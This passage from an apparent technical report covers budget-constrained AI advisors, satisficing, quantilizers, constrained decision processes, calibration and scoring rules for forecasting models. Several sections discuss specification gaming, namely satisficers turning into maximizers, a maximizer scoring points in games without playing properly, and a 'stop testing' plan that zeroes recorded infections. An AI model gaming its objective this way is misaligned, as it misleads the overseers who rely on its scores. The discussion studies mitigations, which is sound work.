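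A tight limit on the search mostly makes the forecasts worse. Suppose the advisor can run only 100 simulated outbreaks, and admits a plan if it overspends in at most 5% of them. Plan A, which actually has a 7% chance of overspending, would pass by luck about 29% of the time. With 2,000 simulations, it would almost never pass.

Side effects are results that neither the budget nor the goal covers, such as a closed market or a hospital ward short of nurses. A decision maker can cap these too ("no more than 200 people in quarantine at once"), but each one needs its own measure and limit.

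### Whether a cap tames an open-ended goal

The goal "prevent every infection" has no natural stopping point, because a system pursuing it could always do a little more. A spending cap seems to provide one, since the effort has to end when the money runs out. This works for a taxi ride but less well for an outbreak.

A cap on this year's payments would allow a plan in which the office spends 390,000 dollars this year and signs a vaccine contract that commits it to two million next year. Borrowing raises the same problem. Lin and colleagues include credit in a simulated warehouse because drawing on it gives the agent cash now and creates pressure to repay later. The office could handle ordinary loans by counting every commitment in full when it signs. If a guarantee costs money only if the outbreak returns, the advisor would have to forecast that payment like any other uncertain cost.

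Caps don't limit resources that nobody listed. The health office pays nothing for sixty nurses on loan from the hospital, or for the wages people lose in quarantine. A maximizer would rely heavily on these resources because they are free in its accounts. The office can add nurses to the list of caps once somebody thinks of them, but any resource nobody thinks of stays uncapped.

The hardest case is an extreme plan that fits the budget. The police could seal off the district for three months, which would cost the health office only 40,000 dollars for notices because the police department would pay the wages. Or the office could stop testing, which would cut recorded infections to zero and save money. A cap rules out neither plan. It may even make them more likely to be chosen, because it removes moderate but expensive options such as plan B, and drastic measures are often cheap for whoever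 orders them.

So a cap limits a plan's impact only to the extent that the impact uses up a capped resource. The health office is protected here mainly because an official reads "seal off the district" and crosses it out. That depends on the official understanding what the plan would do, which, as Armstrong's examples showed, gets harder as plans get longer.

### Settling for good enough

Another approach is to accept a plan that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. As *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) summarises his 1955 account, a decision maker sets an aspiration level kᵢ for each criterion i and accepts an option if its value vᵢ satisfies vᵢ ≥ kᵢ on every criterion. If the health office wants a median of at most 100 infections and a mean cost of at most 400,000 dollars, only plan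 A in the table meets both limits. The feasible set applies this kind of test only to cost and leaves the reader to decide how many infections are acceptable.

*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes the target in satisficing as a range of acceptable results, with behaviour changing once a result falls inside it. In the simple learning rule the paper studies, exploration never settles if the standard for an acceptable result is too high. Similarly, an office that insisted on a median of ten infections for 400,000 dollars would keep sending the advisor back for more plans.

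Satisficing makes an extreme plan unnecessary but doesn't exclude it. Sealing off the district would probably meet both of the office's levels. There is also a question of stability when the satisficer is an AI agent. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes one that values each paperclip at one point and wants an expected score of nine. It is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten paperclips, since 0.9 × 10 = 9, and it has no need to fill the universe with them. But as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) notes, building a maximizer is a very effective way to reach such a target, and nothing in the definition forbids it. (MIRI is the later name of the Singularity Institute that Karnofsky criticised.)

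### Quantilizers

MIRI's post introduces a proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor that deals with extreme plans by making them improbable. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D, for example the plans that experienced health officials would propose, each with the probability that they would propose it. It ranks the plans by the score U, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. In the notation of Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, the probability of choosing plan a is

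Q(a) = D(a)/q if a is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise,

with a small adjustment for the plan on the boundary. With q = 1 the quantilizer simply imitates the officials. As q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximizer, restricted to plans the officials might conceivably propose.

No plan is more than 1/q times as likely under Q as it was under D, so for any harm h(a) that U fails to count, the expected harm under Q is at most 1/q times the expected harm under D. Suppose the officials would come up with 1,000 equally likely plans, and one of them, "stop testing", gets the highest score even though it does serious harm that U doesn't count. A maximizer picks it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the best 100 plans, so it picks this one 1% of the time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in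 it.

Most actions in a quantilizer's base distribution have to be sound, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trustworthy distribution would come from. MIRI also notes that the risk multiplies over repeated decisions. With q = 0.1, a single harmful choice can become 10 times as likely, a harmful combination of two choices 100 times, and a combination of six a million times. Quantilizers also do badly, according to MIRI, when ordinary actions already tend to have very good or very bad effects, since ten times the harm of an ordinary action may then be severe.

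Carey found that the guarantee is worth having only when the hidden benefits that U misses are limited, though the hidden harms may be unlimited. If the harms are limited and the benefits are not, either plain imitation or plain maximizing gives a better guarantee. If both are unlimited, only imitation gives any guarantee. In *When to use quantilization*, he doubts that a fully general, autonomous task would meet the requirement, but leaves open whether some useful narrower tasks would.

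Carey's experiments used three simple computer games with a deliberately flawed score. Quantilizers beat a maximizer in all three, because the maximizer earned points without playing properly. They clearly beat imitation in one game, but only with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was the pinball game, the only one of the three to which the theory's guarantee applied. Carey's claim in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks somewhat overstates the results.

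*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) rejects all methods that make an agent optimize less, on the grounds that they restrict planning even where it is harmless and are probably not worth the loss of performance.

A quantilizer would be a poor way for an outcome advisor to make the final choice, because a health office would struggle to justify a randomly chosen plan to the public. It seems more useful for drawing up the list of options, since an advisor that samples from the better plans officials would propose is less likely to suggest a bizarre plan. Showing several plans gives up some of this protection. If the advisor shows five plans drawn with q = 0.1, the chance that "stop testing" is among them rises to 5%, and the official may choose it because its forecast looks so good.

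### Constrained decision processes

So far the office has chosen a plan once. In reality it would look at the case numbers every week and adjust. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process, which consists of states (this week's cases and the money left), actions (trace, vaccinate, wait) and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action at each step. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) defines the constrained version, in which the decision maker looks for the policy that minimizes one expected cost while other expected costs stay below fixed bounds:

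minimize E[Σ γᵗ · infectionsₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ · spendingₜ] ≤ 400,000

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later outcomes. Planning within a resource cap doesn't require an exchange rate between infections and dollars, as a utility function would, so it is attractive to a decision maker who has a budget but no utility function.

But the constraint caps only the mean, so it has the same weaknesses as in the outbreak example, including the lottery between B and C. Discounting also makes it possible again to get around the cap by borrowing, because later spending counts for less. If γ is 0.9 per month, 100,000 dollars spent ten months from now counts as only about 35,000. And someone has to supply the transition probabilities, which for a new disease may be little better than guesses.

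*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem when one system serves many users. If a single constraint applies to all of them together, the system can exceed tight budgets and offset the excess by underspending on generous ones. Average spending then meets the constraint, even though a user with 30 euros pays 45. The paper proposes a separate constraint for each budget level. Other researchers, including Dev and colleagues, directly limit the probability of an overrun.

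All of these methods produce a policy for an agent to follow. An outcome advisor could treat the policy as one more option ("trace contacts until there are 50 cases a week, then vaccinate") and forecast its results next to those of the fixed plans.

### How well language models keep to a budget

Showing a language model prices and a running total helps it stay within a budget, but it may still overspend. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 765 tasks that required paid online tools. Each task had a budget of 50, and each tool use cost between 5 and 50. Without price information, GPT-4.1 mini stayed within the budget on 34.5% of tasks. With prices and a running total, it did so on 67.2%, which means it still overspent on about a third. GPT-5 nano overspent on 12.4%.

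Software that blocks unaffordable purchases prevents overspending, but how many tasks the agent solves depends heavily on how the software decides what to block. The best method in the study forecasts the cost of finishing the task before allowing each purchase. It simulates the agent's remaining plan and divides each tool's price by the estimated chance that the tool delivers what the agent needs, so a tool that costs 10 and works half the time counts as 20. With this method, GPT-4.1 mini solved 63.8% of the tasks, compared with 44.9% with a simpler blocking method and 30.9% when it had only the prices and the running total.

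Training can also teach models to stay within a limit. Lamb and colleagues trained small Qwen3.5 models on office-type tasks with limits on steps, tool calls or text. They measured compliance (how often the agent finishes within the limit) separately from success within the limit. The distinction matters because an agent that gives up immediately complies perfectly. Before training, the larger model kept to its text limit less than half the time, even though it was shown how much remained at every turn. Penalties for exceeding a limit improved both measures, and the improvement carried over to limits the models had never seen. The harshest simple penalty, which ranks a failure within the limit above a success outside it, generally gave the best compliance but reduced success somewhat. No method achieved perfect compliance in every setting.

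These studies concern agents using their own budgets. An advisor has to predict the resources a plan will need, and Lin and colleagues tested this ability more directly. They recorded complete runs of five leading models on four kinds of task, then replayed part of each run and asked the model to either estimate a range for the resources still needed or say that the task was impossible. All five models underestimated more often than they overestimated on every kind of task. In the simulated warehouse, the ranges contained the actual amount between 17% and 50% of the time. In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone.

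Training a small model on a box-pushing puzzle raised the share of its ranges that contained the true figure from 10.5% to 47%. Lin and colleagues present 47% as the ceiling, but their additional results include 78.5% for costs in the warehouse task. Models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their score on another, which is discouraging for an advisor that must forecast things as different as taxi fares and epidemics.

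Newer models have since surpassed the ones in that study. In November 2026, Dev and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon in a role close to an advisor's, submitting travel plans without buying anything. Each model had the three planning programs as tools and was given a rule that a plan could have at most a 10% chance of overspending. Between 15% and 30% of their plans broke the rule. Most broke it only slightly, with a typical true chance of 10.3%, because the models had tuned their plans to sit right at the limit in the simulated scenarios they had. A checker that used the same scenarios barely helped. When no plan could fit the budget, the models correctly reported this 95% of the time.

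In Dev and colleagues' own system, ordinary software does the budget arithmetic, and a language model only reads the request and words the answer. None of the system's plans broke the rule in an independent simulation that used the same cost model. The language model's reading still needs to be checked. Claude Sonnet 5 alone handled 70% of the test requests correctly, which rose to 97% when the software required every figure to come from the user's own words and asked a question if an amount, a date or a destination was unclear.

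## What calibrated probabilities promise

A rule such as "at most a 5% chance of overspending" protects the health office only if the 5% is accurate, and the office can judge that only from the advisor's calibration over many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability p it gives, the events it assigns that probability happen a fraction p of the time. For example, of the trains that a calibrated advisor gives an 85% chance of arriving by nine, 85% do.

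Real forecasters rarely match exactly, so researchers measure the gap. They sort the forecasts into bins of similar probability, compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened, and average the differences. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (nᵢ/n) × |fᵢ − pᵢ|

Here n is the number of forecasts, nᵢ the number in bin i, pᵢ the average forecast in that bin, and fᵢ the share of forecast events in that bin that happened. Suppose an advisor forecasts whether each of 200 trains will arrive in time. It gives 100 trains an 85% chance, and 75 arrive in time. It gives 60 a 50% chance, and 33 do (55%). It gives 40 a 10% chance, and 4 do. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.065, an average gap of 6.5 percentage points.

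Part of such a gap can be due to chance. If a perfectly calibrated advisor made only 20 forecasts of 85%, the share that came true would still differ from 85% by about six percentage points on average. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each ECE with the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model with the same stated probabilities would get by chance.

### Models that return only probabilities

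In 2026, several developers released models that are easy to check in this way because they return probabilities and no text. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) calls them typed decision models. The user supplies a situation, a question and a list of possible answers, and the model gives each answer a probability. To sort a customer's message, a company might supply the options "billing", "shipping" and "technical" and get back 97% for billing. Its software can then act alone if the probability is high enough, and otherwise pass the message to a person.

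The best-known advisor of this kind is Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, which has not published its design. Laya is an open model that anyone can run and retrain. The developers of both say they train for calibration, but ordinary language models can do the same job. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) labelled the options A, B, C and so on, and read the probability that a model assigned to each letter as its next token. With this method and no further training, the open model Gemma 4 31B scored 79.6 on their test of accuracy and calibration, against 80.1 for Jev.

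Jev's calibration depends heavily on the questions. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, pooled 279,925 of its multiple-choice answers from 22 datasets and found an ECE of 0.028. The ECE was 0.279 on one of those datasets, which has noisy emotion labels. Jev was overconfident by 5.8 to 13.6 percentage points on the medical benchmarks in *Jev in Medicine* (2026), but underconfident on every question in Sharma and colleagues' main calibration test. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) explains that calibration depends on the data as well as the model, so it need not carry over from one set of texts to another. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), a review of the first 28 papers on these models, also calls calibration "workload-dependent".

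Even good calibration can't establish whether a single answer is correct. In Brom and Weigang's Portuguese test, Jev gave 728 answers a probability of 1.00. Four of them were wrong, and nothing in the output distinguished them from the other 724. Jev rounds to two decimals, so 1.00 can mean 99.5%, which is compatible with four errors.

### What calibration leaves out

An advisor can be perfectly calibrated without using any information about the current day. If trains arrive in time on 80% of all mornings, an advisor that always answers 80% has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but the traveller can't tell from its forecasts which mornings require a taxi.

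Good calibration overall can also hide opposite errors in two groups. Suppose an advisor forecasts a 30% chance of exceeding 200 infections for each of 100 outbreaks near the port and 100 in the old town. If 50 outbreaks near the port and 10 in the old town exceed that number, the total is 60 out of 200, or 30%. The advisor is still badly wrong in both districts, and an office at the port would face large outbreaks far more often than it had planned for.

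Brom and Weigang found large hidden errors in a multilingual version of Laya. After temperature scaling, which uses one setting to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, the ECE on Portuguese requests was 0.045 overall but 0.312 for requests about dates and times. Some of the difference, though probably not most of it, arises because chance gaps are larger in small groups. In Deußer and colleagues' tests, Jev's probabilities of "yes" were too low on average for single yes/no questions and too high when a request asked about many labels together. They averaged 46.5% on the single questions, where the right answer was yes 51.8% of the time, and 20.9% on the labels, of which only 4.1% applied.

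A stricter standard called multicalibration requires stated probabilities to match frequencies within each of many groups. A health office is unlikely to have enough past cases in every group to check this.

### Scores that reward honest forecasts

ECE is a poor basis for rewarding an advisor, since an advisor that always states the base rate gets a perfect ECE. A scoring rule instead penalizes each forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared error (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For an 85% forecast that the train will arrive in time, the penalty is 0.0225 if it does and 0.7225 if it is late. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which makes the penalties 0.16 and 1.90. Pre-training applies the logarithmic score to a language model's predictions of the next token.

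Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. For the Brier score, the proof takes one line of algebra. If the advisor's own probability is q and it reports p, its expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the report, and the first term is zero only when p = q. An advisor that calculates 85% for the train but reports 70% therefore raises its expected penalty from 0.1275 to 0.15.

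Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, an advisor that believed an outcome was 85% likely would do best to report 100%, which would cut its expected penalty from 0.255 to 0.15. Developers also use proper scores as training rewards, but Brom and Weigang point out that a proper training objective doesn't guarantee calibration on new data.

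The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic penalty is infinite if something happens that the forecaster gave a probability of zero. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), Jev estimated the probability that sources supported various claims, and its average logarithmic score was 1.133. Ten claims on which it was certain and wrong accounted for 62% of the total. The average depends on how the researchers treat a reported zero, which could be any value below 0.005 before rounding. Counting it as 0.005 lowers the average to 0.544. The Brier score, which hardly changes with this choice, was 0.153, compared with 0.250 for always answering 50%.

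The algebra in the proof also splits the Brier score into parts, as Allan Murphy showed in 1973. Among forecasts that share the probability pᵢ, the average penalty is (pᵢ − fᵢ)² + fᵢ(1 − fᵢ). Averaging over all the groups, with f as the overall share of events that happened, gives

Brier score = Σ (nᵢ/n)(pᵢ − fᵢ)² − Σ (nᵢ/n)(fᵢ − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first term is the squared calibration error. The second is resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Higher resolution lowers the penalty. The third term depends only on the events.

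Suppose it snows on a quarter of mornings, and the train arrives in time on 95% of clear mornings and 35% of snowy ones, or 80% of all mornings. Three advisors would score as follows.

| Forecast on clear / snowy mornings | ECE | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 95% / 35% | 0 | 0 | 0.068 | 0.093 |
| 99% / 15% | 0.080 | 0.011 | 0.068 | 0.104 |

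The third advisor is overconfident and has the worst ECE. But its forecasts take the snow into account, and its Brier score is much better than that of the advisor that always forecasts 80%.

*Jev in Medicine* shows that a model can make fewer confident errors without being more useful. Jev gave a probability of at least 90% to 48 of its 346 wrong answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol did so for 180 of its 237. Yet among the roughly half of each model's answers with the highest probabilities, GPT-6 Sol was at least as accurate as Jev, with about 94% right for both.

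### From a probability to a choice

Suppose the health office stores vaccines worth 100,000 dollars, and a power cut would spoil them. For 10,000 dollars it can hire a generator that removes the risk. Hiring it pays on average if the cost C is less than the probability p times the loss L. This gives the cost-loss rule:

protect if p > C/L

The threshold here is 10%. If the true probability of a power cut is 15% but the advisor states 5%, the office doesn't hire the generator. Its expected cost is then 0.15 × 100,000 = 15,000 dollars, instead of the 10,000 dollars it would have spent on the generator. The office also believes its expected loss is only 5,000 dollars, so it may set aside too little money.

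A forecast can be far off without doing any harm. If the advisor had forecast 40%, it would have missed by 25 points instead of 10, and the office would still have hired the generator. If the true probability were 11% and the forecast 9%, the office would make the wrong choice but lose only 1,000 dollars on average.

If protection only reduces the risk, the office must compare C/L with the size of the reduction. The airport taxi costs 16 euros more than the train and cuts the chance of being late by 8 percentage points, so it is worth taking when 16/L is less than 0.08. That means L must exceed 200 euros, the same threshold as before. A decision maker therefore needs a forecast for each option, and an error in either forecast can change the choice.

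Small probabilities matter a great deal when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Sharma and colleagues tested models on phishing emails, assuming that a missed attack is as bad as 20 false alarms. Under that assumption, flagging an email is better than not flagging it if the probability p that it is phishing is above 4.8% (20p > 1 − p). Jev was so underconfident that it gave nearly all the legitimate emails a probability above this threshold, and the rule flagged 498 of 500 emails.

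In another test, the models assigned priorities to customer requests, and ranking a request too low carried twice the penalty of ranking it too high. Using Jev's most probable answer led to a total penalty of 1,080 points per 10,000 decisions. Using its probabilities to pick the answer with the lowest expected penalty raised the total to 2,300. For Kev-4B, a less accurate open model, the same method reduced the total from 8,980 to 5,000. Using a model's probabilities can thus help when its most probable answers are poor, but it can do harm when those answers are already good, unless someone corrects the probabilities first.

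Correcting a probability can reverse the decision based on it. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, tested Jev on questions that contained enough information to calculate the true probability. Jev's probabilities were off by an average of 8 percentage points when it answered yes/no questions, but by 24 when it chose between the options "True" and "False". In Porcedda's worked example, a wrong action costs 100, and passing the case to a person costs 45. The stated probability that a statement is true is 63%, so acting as if it were true has the lowest expected cost, 37. After the probability is corrected to 40%, acting as if the statement were false has the lowest expected cost.

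### Accuracy where it affects the choice

Since some errors never change a decision, an advisor may not need to get every probability right. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, build a standard called decision calibration on this idea. It starts from a set of loss functions, which state what each action would cost under each outcome, and the decision rules that go with them. A forecaster is decision calibrated for that set if the average loss that users calculate from its forecasts equals the average loss they actually suffer:

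E[loss(Ŷ, δ(p))] = E[loss(Y, δ(p))]

δ(p) is the action that a rule assigns to the forecast p, Ŷ is an outcome drawn at random from the forecast, and Y is the real outcome. The equation must hold for every loss function and rule in the set that share the same actions.

The office's rule for hiring the generator sorts days into those with forecasts above 10% and those below. If the average forecast in each group matches the frequency of power cuts in that group, the office can estimate its average losses correctly, and it can't do better by ignoring the forecasts and always or never hiring the generator. A forecast of 40% can still stand for a real risk of 60% if other forecasts above 10% are too high by the same total amount.

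This standard takes far less data to check than full calibration. Full calibration covers every distribution a forecaster might give, and the number of these can grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. Zhao and colleagues prove that if users choose among a limited number of actions, the data needed to check this standard grow only polynomially with the numbers of actions and outcomes. Their correction method looks for the grouping of forecasts with the largest average errors, shifts the forecasts in each group to remove those errors, and repeats.

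They tried the correction on a model that sorts pictures of skin lesions into seven categories. In an example where a hospital decides whether to treat, its actual losses were generally much greater than the losses predicted from the original forecasts. After the correction, the predicted and actual losses almost matched. But across 500 randomly generated loss functions, actual losses fell only slightly, so the main benefit was a better estimate of the losses to expect from each decision.

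An advisor that always states the base rate meets this standard too, so Zhao and colleagues also require that the correction not increase the squared error. They warn that the guarantee covers averages, not individual decisions. Suppose the advisor forecasts a 5% chance of a power cut on 300 days. On 100 of them a storm makes the real risk 15%, and on the other 200 there is no risk. The forecasts are calibrated, but the office makes the 5,000-dollar mistake described above on every stormy day.

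### Accuracy promises that failed

A company using a typed decision model may want to promise that at least 95% of the answers it acts on without a human check are right. To do this, it sets a probability threshold and sends every answer below it to a person. Brom and Weigang's audit, dated 3 December 2026, tested whether such promises hold.

The simplest method takes a sample of questions with known answers and picks the lowest threshold at which the accepted answers reach 95% accuracy. Because it stops as soon as the sample meets the target, the true accuracy tends to be close to the target and often falls below it. The audit ran 190 evaluations of Jev and various versions of Laya, drawing thousands of samples in each. It allowed the true accuracy to miss the target in 5% of the samples, and the simple method clearly exceeded that limit in 147 of the 190 evaluations.

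A stricter method, Learn then Test, starts from the highest threshold and lowers it only while a statistical test supports the promise. It stayed within the limit in all 190 evaluations but accepted fewer answers. For Jev, the average number accepted fell from 659 to 478 per 1,000 questions.

Showing that a model is as accurate as promised takes many cases, even if it makes no mistakes. A model that is right 95% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of getting 58 answers in a row right, so supporting a promise of 95% accuracy takes a perfect record of roughly that length. A promise of 99% takes about 300 correct answers in a row. A customer service department could collect that many quickly, but a city health office will never see 300 comparable outbreaks.

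Some questions do not contain enough information to reach the promised accuracy at any confidence threshold. On political claims that fact-checkers had rated on a six-level scale, only 45% of Jev's 20 most confident answers were right. Conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers, had to return about four of the six ratings for the set to include the right one 90% of the time.

These guarantees also require new questions to resemble the sample. Brom and Weigang set Jev's threshold on 1,000 requests in American English, then applied it to a separate set of requests in 51 other locales (languages or regional varieties). The 95% guarantee held in 8 of them, and Learn then Test did no better than the simple method. Jev's ECE stayed between 0.009 and 0.030 in every locale, so checking calibration would not have revealed the problem. In English, 96.2% of the accepted answers were right,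 which left a margin of only 1.2 percentage points, and most of the other locales lost at least that much accuracy. The failures varied in size, with some locales barely missing the target and the worst losing 9.4 points. Ordinary typing errors also broke guarantees set on clean text.

Picking the highest-scoring answer can make its stated probability too high, even when the questions stay the same. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that checks other models' answers. Answers it rated 80% to 90% likely to be correct were right 92% of the time. When it picked the highest-scoring of 32 candidates, answers with the same rating were right only 78% of the time. The top score often goes to an answer that the checker has overrated, just as selection in Dev and colleagues' simulations favoured travel plans whose costs had been underestimated by chance. An advisor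 that ranks many plans and reports the forecast for the top one has the same problem.

### A right answer is different from a good outcome

These audits mostly test the probability that an answer matches a label someone has already settled. An outcome advisor has to give the probabilities of what would happen if the office carried out each plan.

Suppose the health office asks a typed model, "Which plan should we adopt?" and gets 80% for contact tracing and 20% for the telephone line. The 80% is the model's probability that contact tracing is the right answer, not that it would stop the outbreak. If tracing worked 30% of the time and the telephone line 10%, tracing would be the better plan but would still usually fail. The 80% also can't be used in the cost-loss rule, and it leaves out the one-in-ten chance that tracing ends with more than 260 infections.

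The office could get an outcome distribution from the same model by naming one plan in the question and offering ranges of infections as the possible answers. Good results on labels, however, would not show that this distribution was accurate. Researchers can grade every label because the right department for a customer's message doesn't depend on what the software does. But if the office chooses contact tracing, nobody can observe how many infections there would have been with the telephone line.

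The limited evidence on prediction is discouraging. Brom and Weigang tested Jev and Laya on M3, a standard collection of time series. Neither predicted the direction of the next monthly value better than a constant answer. Deußer and colleagues had Jev choose moves on a slippery grid, where a step towards the goal can slide sideways into a hole. The best move depends on where each step might lead, but Jev almost never moved away from the goal to avoid a hole.

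## Training a language model to report probabilities

A developer can train a language model to forecast by asking it about events that have already happened, as long as nothing the model reads reveals the result. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, did this with yes/no questions about politics, business, science and sport, using proper scoring rules as the reward. Using past events also partly meets LawZero's condition of consequence invariance.

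### From a news story to a reward

Every question had a cutoff date, and the model had access only to articles published by then. One question, with a cutoff of 15 January 2026, was whether the Trump administration would officially announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March. The model made forecasts 7 to 90 days ahead. A separate system read later articles and recorded the outcome without seeing any forecast. Turtel and colleagues left out questions that had no clear answer.

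Filtering articles by date is not always enough, because the model's pre-training text may already contain the outcome. Xu and colleagues call this parametric leakage. A model that has memorized who won an election can get a perfect score without learning anything about forecasting elections. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, avoided the problem by training only on events that happened after their starting model was released.

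For each question, Turtel and colleagues had the model write eight answers, each with its own reasoning and a final probability. The scoring rule grades each probability against the outcome. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average score of the group:

Aᵢ = S(pᵢ, y) − (1/K) Σ S(pⱼ, y)

S is the scoring rule (higher is better), K is the number of answers, pᵢ is the probability in answer i, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Training then makes the text of answers with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely. Nobody grades the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reinforcement as a well-argued forecast with the same probability.

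Suppose there is a 20% chance of a rail strike, and four answers give probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. If the reward is the negative Brier score, the advantages are as follows.

| Forecast | Advantage if no strike | Advantage if strike | Average advantage | Average after dividing by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.115 | −0.285 | 0.035 | 0.43 |
| 20% | 0.085 | −0.115 | 0.045 | 0.39 |
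| 30% | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.23 |
| 60% | −0.235 | 0.365 | −0.115 | −1.05 |

The 10% answer gets the largest advantage if there is no strike, and the 60% answer gets it if there is one. The correct answer, 20%, does best only on average over many such questions, so this kind of training needs a lot of them.

### Two adjustments that distort the incentive

The usual version of this algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the strike example, the standard deviation is 0.139 without a strike and 0.239 with one. Dividing by the smaller number enlarges the advantages more on days without a strike, so strikes have less influence on training than they should. The last column of the table shows that the 10% forecast now has a higher average advantage than the correct 20% forecast.

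Ye and colleagues derive the probability that such training aims at. It comes from dividing the true probability of each outcome by the standard deviation of the scores under that outcome, then rescaling so that the results add up to 1. For these four forecasts, that gives

(0.2/0.239) / (0.2/0.239 + 0.8/0.139) ≈ 0.13

Training pushes the model towards forecasting 13% for strikes that happen 20% of the time. As its forecasts fall, the two standard deviations change and the target falls further.

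Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, simulated 20 kinds of question, each with its own true frequency of "yes". With the division, the model ended up answering 1% for every kind with a frequency below 50% and 99% for every kind above it, the most extreme answers it could give. They also used the results of real experiments to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict whether altering a gene would strongly affect a cell. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy was about the same, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

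Ye and colleagues found the same pattern on questions with several possible answers. Dividing by the standard deviation worsened both the Brier and the logarithmic score but barely changed how often the most probable answer was correct. In theory, the division can also flatten a distribution over several outcomes, but in their runs it made the forecasts too extreme.

The other common adjustment is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the trained model's output probabilities move away from the original model's. If the original model tends to forecast 40% when 20% would be right, the penalty keeps the trained model's forecasts too high. Turtel and colleagues left out both the division and the penalty and only subtracted the group average.

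### Five scoring rules compared

Every proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best policy in the long run, but training runs are short. To test whether the choice of rule matters in practice, Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions with five different rewards, keeping everything else about the training the same. They then tested it on 965 other questions.

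Two of the rewards were the logarithmic and Brier scores. A third, the spherical score, divides the probability p given to what happened by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The remaining two belong to the beta family, whose formula amounts to an average over many decision makers like the health office, each with its own threshold for acting. A forecast loses points for every threshold at which it would have led to the wrong choice. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to thresholds around 12%, close to the office's 10% threshold for hiring a generator, and Beta(8,8) gives most weight to those near 50%.

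Each model made five forecasts per test question. The table shows the results across all forecasts, along with the results for a forecaster that always gives the test set's base rate. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't.

| Reward in training | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty | ECE | Correct ranking |
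|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 73.5% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 73.7% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 73.7% |
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 72.5% |
| Always 28.5% | 0.204 | 0.598 | 0 | 50% |

With the logarithmic reward, the Brier score fell from 0.186 to 0.165 and the ECE from 0.110 to 0.043. The original model's Brier score was only slightly better than that of a forecaster that always predicts 28.5%, and training more than doubled the margin. The 99% confidence interval for the improvement in Brier score is 0.008 to 0.034, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to the choice of test questions.

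More of the gain seems to come from better calibration than from telling likely events apart from unlikely ones. An ECE of 0.110 implies a calibration term of at least 0.110² = 0.012 in the Brier score. Perfectly correcting the original model's probabilities would therefore have lowered its score to about 0.174, achieving more than half of the improvement. Turtel and colleagues reach a similar result with a statistical model that splits the gain into three parts. With the logarithmic reward, the gain was about 10% of the original Brier score. Reduced bias accounted for 6.1 percentage points, reduced random noise for 2.6, and better use of information for 1.3. With the Brier reward, better use of information accounted for 3.7 points. They did not test a simple correction of the original model's probabilities, which would take much less computation than reinforcement learning.

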